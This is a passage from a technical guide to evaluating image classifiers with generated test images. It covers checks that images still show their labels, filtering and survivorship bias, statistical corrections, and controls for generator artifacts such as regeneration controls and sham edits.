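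A tester can match the severity of two shifts, such as snow and cartoon style, so that people rate them as equally strong or recognise the object equally often under both. The two methods may give different results, so a report that compares shifts should state which one it used.

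## Checking that the image still shows what its label says

A test image takes its label from the source photograph or the prompt, but the generated image may not match that label. Besides the stapler in the "space bar" image, Prabhu and colleagues found a purple howler monkey among LANCE's edits. Weather can also hide the object. When Dünkel and colleagues compared snow, rain and fog, fog lowered accuracy the most, perhaps because it can cover most of an animal. If no fox is visible, the test still counts any answer other than "fox" as an error, even though the classifier has made no real mistake.

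A checker therefore has to ask whether the picture is plausible, whether it still shows the class, and whether the requested change happened. The answers can differ for the same picture:

| Image | Plausible? | Still shows the class? | Change happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Howler monkey", turned purple | No | Probably | Yes |
| "Space bar", with a stapler instead of the typewriter | Yes | No | Yes |
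| "Fox", completely hidden by fog | Yes | Nobody can tell | Yes |
| "Fox", with no snow although the prompt asked for it | Yes | Yes | No |

Dünkel and colleagues call a picture that no longer shows its class an *out-of-class image*. Such images make the accuracy drop look too large. Images without the requested change make it look too small. If snow really costs a classifier 12 points and a quarter of the "snow" images have no snow, the test shows a drop of about 9. An implausible image doesn't bias the drop in either direction, but it tests a condition that the classifier may never meet. (Generator flaws that leave the label intact are a separate problem.)

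Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They distinguish validity from realism, since people may recognise a digitally altered dog that looks quite unreal. But a valid image can still have the wrong label. One program in their study, Sinvad, started from house numbers showing a 5 and changed them until a classifier misclassified them. People accepted 90 per cent of the results as house numbers, but only 9 per cent of those still showed a 5.

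Whether the purple monkey still counts as a howler monkey depends on which properties define the class. Prabhu and colleagues list it as a labelling failure because real howler monkeys are almost always black, red or blond. *ImageNet-D* (2024), a test set of generated objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, handled such cases by asking crowd workers whether they could recognise the object and whether someone could use it as that object. For a teapot with zebra stripes, both answers are yes. The second question makes little sense for animals, so a test that recolours them needs a written rule about which colours an animal can have and still keep its label.

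### Asking people

The 15 people who rated 50 of LANCE's edits, ten of each type, judged the original label still plausible for 95 per cent of the images on average. The figure was highest for adjective edits (99 per cent) and lowest for changes of background or style (93 per cent each). They rated realism at 4.2 out of 5 and the success of the edit at 3.7, so missing or incomplete changes were probably more common than lost labels. With only 50 images, the true share that kept a plausible label could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 98 per cent.

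*DILLEMA* (2025), which describes another method for editing test images with language and diffusion models, reports a lower failure rate. Crowd workers found that only 1 of 300 edited images no longer matched its label. Driving scenes were harder because the edit must preserve several things in each picture. Workers found that roads were still present in 98.9 per cent of cases, vehicles in all cases and pedestrians in 84.6 per cent. The pedestrian figure comes from only 13 usable answers, two of them negative, but a lower rate is plausible because pedestrians often cover few pixels and an editing model can easily paint over them.

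These rates also depend on how the researchers asked the question. Prabhu and colleagues' raters saw the label and only had to confirm it. The students who labelled pictures for CNS-Bench also saw the class name, and often saw several pictures of the same scene in a row. Someone who has just seen a fox in light snow will find it more easily in heavy snow than a classifier that is given only the heavy-snow picture.

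Riccio and Tonella asked people to choose from several options instead. For images that should show a pizza, the options were pizza, the class the classifier had predicted, another real-world object, and no real-world object. This reveals less of the answer. Asking people to name the object without options would be stricter still, but unfair for classes such as "junco", a small bird that many people can't name.

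Crowd workers sometimes click without looking, so Riccio and Tonella included one image with an obvious answer in each survey and excluded everyone who got it wrong. This check detects careless workers, but not careful workers who are too strict. Vendrow and colleagues mixed real ImageNet photographs into their grids, which helps show how strict workers are. Suppose workers recognise a newt in 90 per cent of the real photographs and 81 per cent of the generated ones. The generated images are then 90 per cent as recognisable as the real ones. Since workers also rejected 10 per cent of the real photographs, about half of the 19 per cent rejection rate for generated images reflects strict workers or difficult photographs.

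The rule for combining people's answers also affects which images remain. Suppose two people check each image and each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones, independently. The test loses almost 10 per cent of its good images if one rejection is enough to remove an image, but only 0.25 per cent if both people must reject it, though more bad images then remain. Dünkel and colleagues counted a picture as out of class if either person said so. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two people disagreed, including more than a quarter of the house numbers. These were presumably the ambiguous images, so the rest probably look easier to judge than the full set.

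### Automatic checkers

Balakrishnan and colleagues paid 1.2 cents per rating. At that price, two ratings for each of the 420,000 images generated for CNS-Bench would cost about $10,000. A program can check the images for much less, and can repeat the check whenever the tester changes a setting.

The check that takes the least work is to filter the edited captions before generating any images. Prabhu and colleagues compared LANCE's caption filter with their own judgement on 500 captions. The filter caught 98.4 per cent of the edits that would have changed the label, and 97.2 per cent of its removals were correct. It missed a change from "typewriter" to "painting" in the caption of an image labelled "space bar", because neither word is close in meaning to "space bar". A caption filter also can't detect errors introduced when the image is generated.

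**CLIP text similarity** measures how closely the finished image matches a text description. For an image meant to show a plate in the grass, Vendrow and colleagues check the class and the change separately, using the image's similarity to "a photo of a plate" and to "a photo in the grass". They set the threshold for the change by eye, at the lowest similarity where every image they inspected showed the change. They set the threshold for the class at the 20th percentile of the similarity scores for all real validation photographs of that class.

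That means one in five real photographs would fail the class check, while only 7.4 per cent of the generated images with no requested change did. By CLIP's measure, the generated images are more typical of their class than real photographs are. One likely reason is that CLIP and Stable Diffusion share a text encoder. The filter and the generator may therefore represent a class incorrectly in the same way, in which case the filter will not remove the generator's mistakes.

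**Image-feature similarity** compares the features of the edited image with those of the original. It needs no class name, which helps when CLIP handles that name poorly. But it needs a matching original, so it doesn't work for images generated from prompts alone. It also can't easily distinguish a fox under heavy snow from a fox that has turned into something else, because both images differ greatly from the original.

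Dünkel and colleagues combine the two kinds of similarity. They compare each picture with two captions, such as "a picture of a fox" and "a picture of a fox in heavy snow". They also compare it with its unshifted version, first using image features from CLIP and then from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. They remove a picture if at least two of the four scores fall below their thresholds. They use no network trained on ImageNet, because filtering with one might remove the pictures that are difficult for other ImageNet classifiers.

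The filter may instead favour CLIP and DINOv2, which CNS-Bench also tests. The ten models with the lowest relative corruption errors all belong to these two families. They were trained on far more images than an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so they may really be more robust. But pictures that confused CLIP or DINOv2 were less likely to enter the benchmark, and the results don't show how much that helped these models. The same concern arises when a tester uses one model to choose difficult images for others.

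**Object detectors** draw a box around each object they recognise. Chen and colleagues used one to check image editors. A detector can show that a typewriter is missing even when the rest of the desk looks right, but it may fail to detect a snow-covered fox for the same reasons as the classifier under test. So it is safer to accept an image when the detector finds the object and to ask a person when it doesn't. Testers can also put all three questions to a vision-language model, but they should choose one unrelated to the models under test.

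**Distribution-based validators** check whether an image resembles the classifier's training data. Riccio and Tonella examined two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each trains a variational autoencoder on that data, and the autoencoder should then reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly. DAIV chooses the threshold that best separates the training data from a second, unrelated set of images. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training data alone and sets the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, here 0.01 per cent.

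Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with 220 people on images from five test generators. The tasks were handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet pizzas, and some of the generators changed individual pixels rather than content. Validators and people agreed 78 per cent of the time on average, but this hides how few invalid images the validators caught:

| Task | Images people found invalid | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle |
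|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| House numbers | 70 | 40 | 29 |
| Pizza | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Both validators accepted every pizza image and still reached 87 per cent agreement, because most of the images were valid. ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it can rebuild almost any picture, including a meaningless patchwork. Most of the invalid house numbers that the validators rejected came from one generator, which drew black-and-white digits, but they also rejected all 46 of that generator's digits that people could read. These validators react to unfamiliar colours and textures, which semantic perturbations are often meant to introduce.

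They also don't check which class an image shows, so they accept a perfect 6 labelled "5". Maryam and colleagues left them out of their comparison for both reasons and relied on people instead. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) proposes a compromise that combines measures of how an image has changed with active learning, in which the program selects which images people should label. The method reached an average accuracy of 97 per cent, well above two earlier validators given the same amount of human labelling.

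### What filtering costs

To measure how well their filter works, Dünkel and colleagues needed correct labels for about 18,000 snow and cartoon pictures. They accepted a picture automatically when DINOv2 and at least one of three ordinary classifiers recognised the object and the CLIP text similarity was high enough. Two of 14 graduate students looked at each of the remaining 2,700 pictures and labelled it "class", "partial class properties" or "not class". A ladybird without spots, for example, counted as partial. Accepting pictures automatically saves a great deal of work, but it can let through a picture whose object has vanished if the classifiers predict the right class from the background.

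About 11 per cent of the shifted pictures in this set no longer clearly showed their class. CLIP text similarity alone removed 90 per cent of the out-of-class images, but also 36 per cent of the good ones. The combined filter removed 88 per cent of the out-of-class images and 12 per cent of the good ones.

| | No filter | CLIP alone | Combined filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images left | 1,000 | 586 | 804 |
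| Out-of-class images left | 100 | 10 | 12 |
| Out-of-class share (%) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Good images lost | 0 | 324 | 108 |

The two filtered sets are almost equally clean, but filtering with CLIP alone discards three times as many good images. The discarded images tend to be the difficult ones, because heavy snow or an unusual style makes an object harder for both CLIP and the classifier to recognize. Losing them makes the test smaller and probably easier.

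For example, suppose a classifier gets 180 of the 900 good images wrong, an error rate of 20 per cent, and disagrees with the label on 95 per cent of the out-of-class images. Suppose also that each filter is twice as likely to remove a good image if the classifier gets it wrong. CLIP alone then removes 108 of the 180 real failures, and the measured error is 13.9 per cent. The measured error is 19.3 per cent with the combined filter and 27.5 per cent with no filter. Dünkel and colleagues saw the same pattern with ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell by similar amounts on the human-labelled images and on those from the combined filter, by less after filtering with CLIP alone, and by much more without a filter.

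A filter removes even more pictures when one bad picture disqualifies a whole series, as in CNS-Bench. If the combined filter wrongly removed 12 per cent of good pictures independently, only $0.88^5$, or 53 per cent, of good series with five shifted pictures would be kept. The real errors are probably not independent, since a difficult scene may fail the filter at several levels of shift. After filtering, 46 per cent of the generated pictures remained. Dünkel and colleagues had people check 300 of these, and only 3 did not show the labelled class.

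### Survivorship

Filters remove more images under some changes than under others. These are the shares that passed Vendrow and colleagues' filters for ImageNet*:

| Requested change | Images kept (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6 |
| In bright sunlight | 89.9 |
| In the grass | 80.3 |
| In the snow | 73.2 |
| In the water | 60.1 |
| In the rain | 48.3 |
| Embroidery | 33.0 |
| With a person | 29.9 |

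The comparison images only had to show the class, while the others also had to show the change, so a low pass rate can mean a lost object, a missing change or both. Either way, the remaining images are not a fair sample of the condition. A bird half under water looks less like "a photo of a bird" than one clear of the water, so the filter tends to keep the easier water scenes. The comparison images lose far fewer of their difficult cases, so the measured accuracy drop is too small. This error is likely to be largest for the changes where the filter removes the most images.

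Vendrow and colleagues calculate accuracy for each class, average over classes, and compare the result with the average for the same classes among the unchanged images. This keeps the class mix the same even when some classes lose many water images. They leave out classes with fewer than five remaining images, since an accuracy based on so few would mean little. But the omitted classes may be the ones that look strangest in water, and averaging doesn't correct for the loss of difficult images from the other classes.

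CNS-Bench removes whole series, which keeps the severity levels comparable. But even the mild levels then contain only scenes in which the object stayed recognisable under the strongest shift. A fox that fills the frame is more likely to stay recognisable in heavy snow than one in the distance, so the benchmark may understate how often light snow causes errors on distant foxes.

A tester can estimate what is missing by having people look at a random sample of the rejected images. Suppose the filter keeps 600 of 1,000 water images and a classifier gets 70 per cent of them right. If the sample suggests that half of the 400 rejected images are good after all, and that the classifier gets 40 per cent of those right, its accuracy on all good images is

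$$\frac{600 \times 0.70 + 200 \times 0.40}{800} = 62.5\ \text{per cent}.$$

The filter would have made the drop look 7.5 points smaller. When many rejected images are good, loosening the filter and correcting for the additional bad labels is better.

### Correcting for the bad labels that remain

Let $E$ be the measured error rate, $v$ the share of test images that are invalid because they no longer recognisably show their class, and $e$ the error rate on those images. The measured error is a weighted average, which can be solved for the error on valid images:

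$$E = (1-v)\,E_{\text{valid}} + v\,e \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad E_{\text{valid}} = \frac{E - v\,e}{1-v}$$

If the measured error is 26 per cent, 8 per cent of the images are invalid, and the error on those invalid images, $e$, is 95 per cent, then the error on valid images is $(0.26 - 0.076)/0.92$, or 20 per cent. $e$ can be well below 100 per cent, because a classifier that relies on context may still predict "space bar" for an image of a desk without a keyboard. Testers can measure $e$ by running the classifier on images that people have judged invalid.

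The correction can change a test's conclusion. On LANCE's images, ResNet-50's error rose from 20.1 per cent on the source photographs to 26.0 per cent on the edited ones, a drop in accuracy of about 6 points. If $e$ was 95 per cent, the corrected drop is 2.2 points with 5 per cent of the edited images invalid, as the human study suggests, and it disappears with 8 per cent invalid, which a sample of 50 images can't rule out. If $e$ was 50 per cent and 5 per cent of the images were invalid, the drop is still 4.6 points. Some of the source photographs may also have wrong labels, in which case their error rate should be corrected in the same way.

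Measuring a drop of this size therefore requires people to check more images. In the 8 per cent example, each additional percentage point of invalid images lowers the corrected error by about 0.8 points. If people check 50 random images, uncertainty about the share of invalid images alone leaves a standard error of about 3 points in the corrected figure. Checking 300 reduces this to 1.3 points, and reducing it to half a point takes about 2,000.

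Checking the classifier's errors directly often takes less work. In a test of 1,000 images with the same rates, the classifier makes 260 errors. Reviewers who check them all find that 76 are on invalid images, which leaves 184 real errors. Another 4 invalid images are among the 740 apparently correct answers, but ignoring them changes the error rate only from 20.0 to 19.9 per cent. Reviewers should also see some correctly classified images, so that they can't assume every image is an error. If the test compares several models, reviewers need to check every image that at least one model got wrong. Removing only the invalid images that one model failed on would improve that model's score more than the others'.

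## Separating the generator's artifacts from the intended change

An image can keep its label and show the requested change but still give a misleading result, because the generator may have changed something else. In an extreme case, Vendrow and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised only 2 per cent of the plates. When they replaced the word "plate" with a token learned from ImageNet's pictures of plates, the classifier got 90 per cent right without grass and 75 per cent with it.

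The presence of food explained the difference. The learned token reproduced the food on ImageNet's plates, while almost all the plates generated from the plain prompt were empty. When Vendrow and colleagues used the learned token to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6 per cent. They also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the classifier's predictions again suggested that the missing food caused the drop in accuracy.

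These figures give three different estimates of the effect of grass. Comparing 2 per cent with 90 per cent gives a drop of 88 points, but most of that comes from the missing food. Comparing 2 per cent with the 6 per cent for empty plates gives a drop of 4 points, because there was hardly any accuracy left to lose. Only the comparison between plates that match ImageNet's gives a usable estimate, a drop of 15 points from 90 to 75 per cent.

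The model's failure on empty plates is a real weakness, since an empty plate is still a plate. But a tester who stopped after the first prompt would have wrongly attributed the failure to the grass.

### Three kinds of unwanted difference

Whether an unwanted difference distorts the result depends on whether the comparison images have it too.

| Difference | Example | Effect when the comparison images come from the same generator |
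|---|---|---|
| Low-level trace | Blur, or fur that is too smooth | Cancels if it is equally strong in both sets |
| Distribution mismatch | Plates without food, or the wrong subspecies of wolf | Mostly cancels, unless the classifier already fails on the comparison images |
| Confounding change | Earrings that appear when the generator turns a man into a woman | Doesn't cancel, because it comes with the requested change |

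The same flaw can belong to different categories in different tests. Empty plates are a confounding change if the comparison images show full plates, but a distribution mismatch if the generator leaves every plate empty, whether or not the image contains grass.

Confounding changes often follow stereotypes. Prabhu and colleagues found that in LANCE's images, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" in the caption also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. If a classifier fails on such a picture, the intended change is only one of several possible causes.

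Low-level traces and mismatches both affect what networks learn. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on either images generated by Stable Diffusion or real images from Stable Diffusion's training data. On a dataset of aircraft types, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9 to 68.7 per cent, while the same number of real images raised it to 82.7 per cent. They attribute the gap partly to artifacts such as blur and partly to incorrect details of the classes. These training results don't show how much the same flaws would lower accuracy if they appeared in test images.

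### The regeneration control

A *regeneration control* is an image that has passed through the same generator without any request for a semantic change. It makes it possible to split the accuracy drop in two. With $A_{\text{real}}$, $A_{\text{regen}}$ and $A_{\text{edit}}$ for accuracy on the source photographs, the controls and the edited images,

$$A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{edit}} = (A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{regen}}) + (A_{\text{regen}} - A_{\text{edit}}).$$

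The left side is the gross drop. The first bracket is the drop caused by passing images through the generator, and the second is the net drop, which better estimates the effect of the requested change. The first bracket can be negative, for example if an editor beautifies photographs.

For LANCE, the control is a reconstruction of each photograph from its unchanged caption. The table also includes a set of images made after Prabhu and colleagues replaced a random word in each caption.

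| | Source photographs | Reconstructions | Random word replaced | LANCE's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ResNet-50 (%) | 79.86 | 79.86 | 78.81 | 74.01 |
| Accuracy of ViT-B (%) | 85.42 | 85.42 | 81.91 | 79.00 |
| Accuracy of ConvNeXt (%) | 85.42 | 85.24 | 85.79 | 81.18 |
| Accuracy of CLIP (%) | 56.25 | 55.90 | 50.13 | 48.27 |
| FID from the source photographs | 0 | 13.6 | 51.6 | 55.4 |

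ResNet-50 scored the same before and after reconstruction, so its net drop equals its gross drop of 5.85 points. The other models lost almost no accuracy from reconstruction, with ConvNeXt losing 0.18 points and CLIP 0.35. The paper describes 750 images, but the accuracies in the first two columns fit a set of 576, in which case ConvNeXt's loss would be one image and CLIP's would be two.

Individual answers can change even when overall accuracy stays the same. ResNet-50 had the right label among its top five guesses slightly more often after reconstruction, so some of its answers did change. If ten images had gone from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, the standard error of the zero difference would be about 0.8 points, and a true drop in accuracy of 1 point would be quite possible. A tester should therefore report how many answers changed in each direction, as well as the difference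 in accuracy.

ImageNet-E's control is the background edit with $\lambda = 0$, which only adds noise to a photograph and removes it again. The paper lists the resulting drops under "Inver", and Li and colleagues call them negligible compared with the drops from the edits. That is fair for most models, but the control drops vary enough to change some comparisons. The last column below is a new calculation from their figures.

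| Model | Drop at $\lambda = 0$ | Gross drop, busier background | Net drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 13.35 | 11.38 |
| CLIP, without ImageNet training | 4.88 | 15.28 | 10.40 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 2.17 | 11.83 | 9.66 |
| ViT-B | 0.83 | 8.43 | 7.60 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 1.87 | 8.40 | 6.53 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.69 | 4.86 | 4.17 |

CLIP without ImageNet training is more sensitive to busy backgrounds than ResNet-50 when measured by the gross drop, but less sensitive when measured by the net drop. ViT-B and EfficientNet-B3 have almost the same gross drop, but their net drops differ by about a point.

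The reversal between CLIP and ResNet-50 may still be due to chance. Suppose the edit changes whether the answer is correct on 15 per cent of the 4,352 images for ResNet-50 and on 20 per cent for CLIP. If the two models' changes are independent, the difference between their net drops has a standard error of about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the gross figures don't show CLIP to be more sensitive, and not that ResNet-50 is the more sensitive model.

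Subtracting the drop caused by regeneration also weakens an argument for ImageNet-E's realism. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning CLIP makes it less robust to unfamiliar kinds of images. On ImageNet-E, the fine-tuned version has smaller drops on average, and Li and colleagues suggest this shows how close their images are to ImageNet. But the version without fine-tuning loses 2.71 points more from regeneration alone. With plainer backgrounds, its gross drop is larger than the fine-tuned version's (11.56 against 9.82 points), while its net drop is smaller (6.68 against 7.65). The same reversal occurs with random backgrounds. The apparent advantage of fine-tuning may therefore come partly from better tolerance of the generator's artifacts.

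### How the gap varies between models and generators

How much accuracy a classifier loses from regeneration depends on both the classifier and the generator, so regeneration can change how classifiers rank. CLIP lost more than ResNet-50 from ImageNet-E's generator, yet in Bansal and Grover's test CLIP did better on Stable Diffusion's images than on real ones. A control for one generator is therefore of little use for estimating the effect of another.

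Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, used three recent open generators to make 60,000 pictures of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, then tested 17 classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10. The best, Swin-Base, scored 98.83 per cent on real pictures and 96.86 per cent on generated ones, a gap of about 2 points. ResNet-50 scored 93.66 and 84.73 per cent, a gap of about 9 points.

The gap seems to depend more on earlier training than on architecture. The seven models trained specifically for CIFAR-10 lost 7.4 to 9.1 points. Of the ten pretrained on ImageNet, nine lost 1.8 to 4.3 points, and only the small MNASNet lost more. DenseNet-169, from the first group, lost 8.1 points, while the closely related DenseNet-201, from the second, lost 1.9. If a tester compared these two on generated snow scenes with real photographs as the baseline, DenseNet-201 would look about 6 points more robust even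 if snow affected both equally.

Low-level traces don't explain all of this gap. A fifth of the prompts also asked for difficult pictures, for example with the object partly hidden or at the edge of the frame, and the real CIFAR-10 dataset may contain fewer of these.

Matching generated images more closely to the real dataset removes part of the accuracy gap between the two. Dünkel and colleagues generated images of 100 random ImageNet classes, first from the class names and then from learned tokens. ResNet-50 recognised 68 per cent of the first set and 74 per cent of the second. They list 80 per cent for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's real validation photographs. If that figure also held for these 100 classes, the tokens would remove about half of a 12-point gap. The other half would include the effects of low-level traces left by the generator, details that one token can't capture, and images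 that don't show the object at all.

For this reason, CNS-Bench measures accuracy drops relative to generated images at slider value zero. Comparing two sets of images from the same generator removes any mismatch that affects both equally, while learned tokens bring the generated images closer to ImageNet's.

### Artifacts that grow with the edit

A regeneration control measures the artifacts that appear when an image is regenerated without an edit. Larger edits may produce more of them. In LANCE, the FID from the source photographs was 13.6 for the reconstructions and 55.4 for the edited images. Some of this difference comes from the requested change, but there is also reason to expect more artifacts in the edited images. Null-text inversion pulls each reconstruction back towards the original photograph, but an edited image has no original to pull it towards, so errors can build up.

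ImageNet-E has a similar problem. Its guidance towards busier backgrounds favours noise-like texture as well as dense foliage. The control, at $\lambda = 0$, doesn't use this guidance, so it can't show how much of the 13.35-point drop comes from texture that nobody would recognise as part of a scene.

The $\lambda = 0$ images are not a proper control for the size edits either. Those edits start from less noise, but they also remove the animal, fill the hole and paste the animal back. When the animal was as large as the frame allowed, ResNet-50 lost 2.71 points and ViT-B lost 0.62, compared with 1.97 and 0.83 at $\lambda = 0$. These differences are too small to interpret without a control that removes the animal and puts it back at its original size.

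Physical errors are another kind of artifact that a regeneration control rarely contains. If an editor turns noon into dusk but leaves the dog's short, sharp shadow in place, the light in the picture is inconsistent. The regenerated noon picture has no such error because its shadow was right to begin with. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *PICABench*, collected 900 edits that test for problems of this kind and ran 11 editors on them. The edits cover eight kinds of effect:

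- Light: its path and shadows, reflection, refraction, and the glow of a light source.
- Mechanics: how objects deform, and how a change affects the things around it.
- Changes of state: across a whole scene, as with season or weather, or in one place, as when something melts or gets wet.

Pu and colleagues conclude that current editors still struggle to make physically realistic edits. They also warn that vision-language models given general instructions can rate attractive but impossible pictures highly. For their own, more specific check, annotators mark the regions where the physical evidence should appear, such as a reflective surface. GPT-5 drafts four or five yes-or-no questions about them, and people review the questions. A vision-language model then answers each question from the marked region, and the score is the share of correct answers.

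A tester can use the same kind of question to find out whether physical errors matter to a classifier. If accuracy drops about as much on edits that pass every question as on edits that fail one, physical errors such as impossible shadows are unlikely to be the main cause. The two groups should contain similar classes and similar amounts of change, because heavy snowfall, for example, is harder than light snowfall both to generate and to classify.

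The general condition is easy to write down. Let $\zeta$ be the drop that the requested change would cause in a perfect picture, $a_1$ the extra drop from artifacts in the edited images, and $a_0$ the drop from artifacts in the comparison images. If the effects add up, the measured drop is

$$\zeta + (a_1 - a_0).$$

Comparing matched pairs isolates the intended change only if the artifacts are the same in both members of each pair, if their differences average out to zero, or if the tester can measure the difference with a further control and subtract it. Matched pairs alone don't guarantee any of these. Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, proves a condition of this form for charts of share prices.

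Even this formula is simplified, because artifacts and semantic changes can interact. With the empty plates, for example, emptiness had already lowered accuracy to 6 per cent, so grass could lower it by at most 6 more points.

### Sham edits

A *sham edit* changes a picture about as much as the real edit does, but in a way that should not affect its classification. It serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. If the real edit replaces a lawn with snow, the sham edit can replace the lawn with a different one, using the same mask, noise level and number of steps.

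Suppose a classifier scores 90 per cent on the source photographs, 89 on the regeneration controls, 86 on the sham edits and 78 on the snow edits. Its score on the snow edits is 12 points lower than on the source photographs, 11 lower than on the regeneration controls and 8 lower than on the sham edits. The 8-point drop is the best estimate of the effect of snow if the sham and snow edits leave equally strong artifacts.

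Each way of making test images needs its own controls.

| Method | Regeneration control | Sham edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | The same steps without guidance | Another background of the same kind |
| Caption | Reconstruction from the original caption | A change to an irrelevant detail |
| Instruction | A request to reproduce the scene, though the editor may simply copy the file | A change of similar size to an irrelevant part of the scene |
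| Prompt with a learned token | The same prompt without the change | A prompt for the object's usual surroundings |
| Slider | The same random seed at slider value zero | A slider for an irrelevant property |

LANCE's random-word images are a rough version of a sham edit, with an FID of 51.6, close to the 55.4 of LANCE's own edits. ResNet-50 lost only 1.05 points on them and ConvNeXt gained slightly, so artifacts probably don't explain most of those two models' drops on LANCE's edits. CLIP lost 6.12 points on the random-word images and 7.98 on LANCE's edits. Its drop on LANCE's edits is the largest of the four models when measured from the source photographs, but the smallest, at 1.86 points, when measured from the random-word images.

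This comparison probably removes too much. A random replacement can be a meaningful change, and Prabhu and colleagues don't mention a filter that stops it from replacing the class name. Part of CLIP's loss may therefore be a real response to new content, or to wrong labels. The effect of LANCE's intended changes on CLIP plausibly lies between 1.86 points and 7.63 points, the net drop from the reconstructions.

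Wang matched the size of sham edits more carefully. The study asks whether vision-language models use the parts of a chart that they cite as evidence for a price forecast. One edit changes the cited part, and the sham edit changes an irrelevant part by the same visual distance. With $f$ for the model's forecast, $I$ for the original chart, and $I^E$ and $I^C$ for the two edited versions, the score is

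$$|f(I) - f(I^E)| - |f(I) - f(I^C)|.$$

A positive score means the cited part affects the forecast more than an irrelevant part does. If the two edits differ in size, the resulting error is at most the average mismatch multiplied by the model's greatest sensitivity per unit of distance. Wang changes the price data before drawing the chart, so neither version contains a blurred patch. A tester can't do this with a photo editor, but can still match the two edits by feature distance and drop poorly matched pairs.

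No sham edit is certain to be neutral. A new lawn may hide the dog's feet or add a distracting flowerbed. Using several different sham edits for each photograph reduces this risk, and the variation in results between them shows how much the estimate depends on which edit is used.

### Passing every image through the same editor

If only some pictures in a test come from an editor, any difference between the groups may come from the editor. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem when testing models that answer questions about pictures. One group of pictures contradicts what the models expect, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign, and the other matches it, such as an ordinary octagonal sign. Google's Gemini generated or regenerated the second group too, and both groups went through the same checks, including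 labelling by two annotators who did not see the intended labels.

These edits change the correct answer, so they are not semantic perturbations, but the control works in the same way. In the study, adding 16 worked examples to the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy by 27.2 points on the unexpected pictures and by 2.9 points on the expected ones. If the expected pictures had been untouched photographs, the larger gain might have come from the examples helping the model cope with generated images. Both groups came from Gemini, so that explanation is much less likely. It is still possible, because drawing a diamond-shaped stop sign may leave more artifacts than redrawing an octagonal one.

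Both groups should also have the same resolution, file format and compression. These are easy to match, and resizing, converting or compressing an image leaves its own traces.

### A second generator

If a drop appears with two generators of different design, an artifact peculiar to one of them can't explain it. A tester should first check that both draw about the same amount of snow. Otherwise, drops of 12 and 4 points could mean either that one generator has worse artifacts or that it draws heavier snow.

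Khan and colleagues' results show how much this control can achieve. They trained the same 17 networks to tell real CIFAR-10 pictures from generated ones. The networks were right 97 to 99.9 per cent of the time on new pictures from the three generators used in training. Their accuracy was 79 to 96 per cent on a balanced set of real pictures and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which was not used in training. Nearly all the extra errors were generated pictures classified as real, so the networks had relied partly on cues specific to the first three generators.

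But the networks could still tell the unseen generator's pictures from real ones, even though they had placed the cut-off badly. In at least 98 per cent of random pairings, the generated picture received a higher "generated" score than the real one. Different generators therefore share some traces, and using a second generator does not remove those. Some of the traces may come from resizing, because Khan and colleagues shrank every generated picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 32 by 32, while the real pictures were prepared differently.

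Generator artifacts can be easy to detect and still have little effect on a classifier. Swin-Base told real from generated pictures 99.9 per cent of the time after training for that task, but as an ordinary classifier it lost only 2 points of accuracy on generated pictures. The regeneration control measures how much the artifacts lower accuracy, which can't be inferred from a detector's success.

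A detector can also help to select or weight pairs. Wang trained one to separate the edited charts from ordinary ones by their backgrounds, and it scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To check whether artifacts explained the results, Wang gave more weight to pairs with ordinary-looking backgrounds. If $e_i$ is the detector's estimated probability that pair $i$ comes from the edited set and $d_i$ is the effect measured on that pair, the weighted average is

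$$\frac{\sum_i (1 - e_i)\, d_i}{\sum_i (1 - e_i)}.$$

The weighting changed the share of pairs on which the models moved in the right direction by at most 2.5 percentage points, and that share remained near or below chance. A second score, which didn't use the pairing, fell by 13 to 20 points. Both scores support the conclusion that the models failed to use the evidence, but only the paired score was stable. The weighting also reduced the effective sample size from 351 pairs to 208. It can't correct for artifacts that the detector's inputs miss or that differ between the two members of a pair.

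### Checks outside the edited region

When an edit should affect only part of a photograph, the tester can compare the rest with the source. If an instruction changes the colour of a wall, the dog in front of it should stay the same. The average pixel difference reveals blur and small shifts, and a feature distance reveals changes in content. Most latent diffusion editors compress and rebuild the whole picture, so small pixel differences appear everywhere. The regeneration control shows how large these differences normally are.

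People can also check for unintended changes. In LANCE, 15 raters judged whether all the changes in an image served the requested edit, with an average score of 4.5 out of 5. Background edits scored lowest, at 4.4. Even with an average this high, a few images can have serious unintended changes, such as the lifeguard's changed gender.

If the edit has also changed the image outside the intended region, the tester can paste that outside area back in from the source photograph and run the classifier again. If a wrong answer becomes correct, something outside the region contributed to the error. The new seam could also affect the answer, so the control images need the same pasting.

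Adding snow, dusk or a new style should change the whole picture, so no region lies outside the edit. The tester then has to rely on sham edits, a second generator or real photographs.

### A few real photographs

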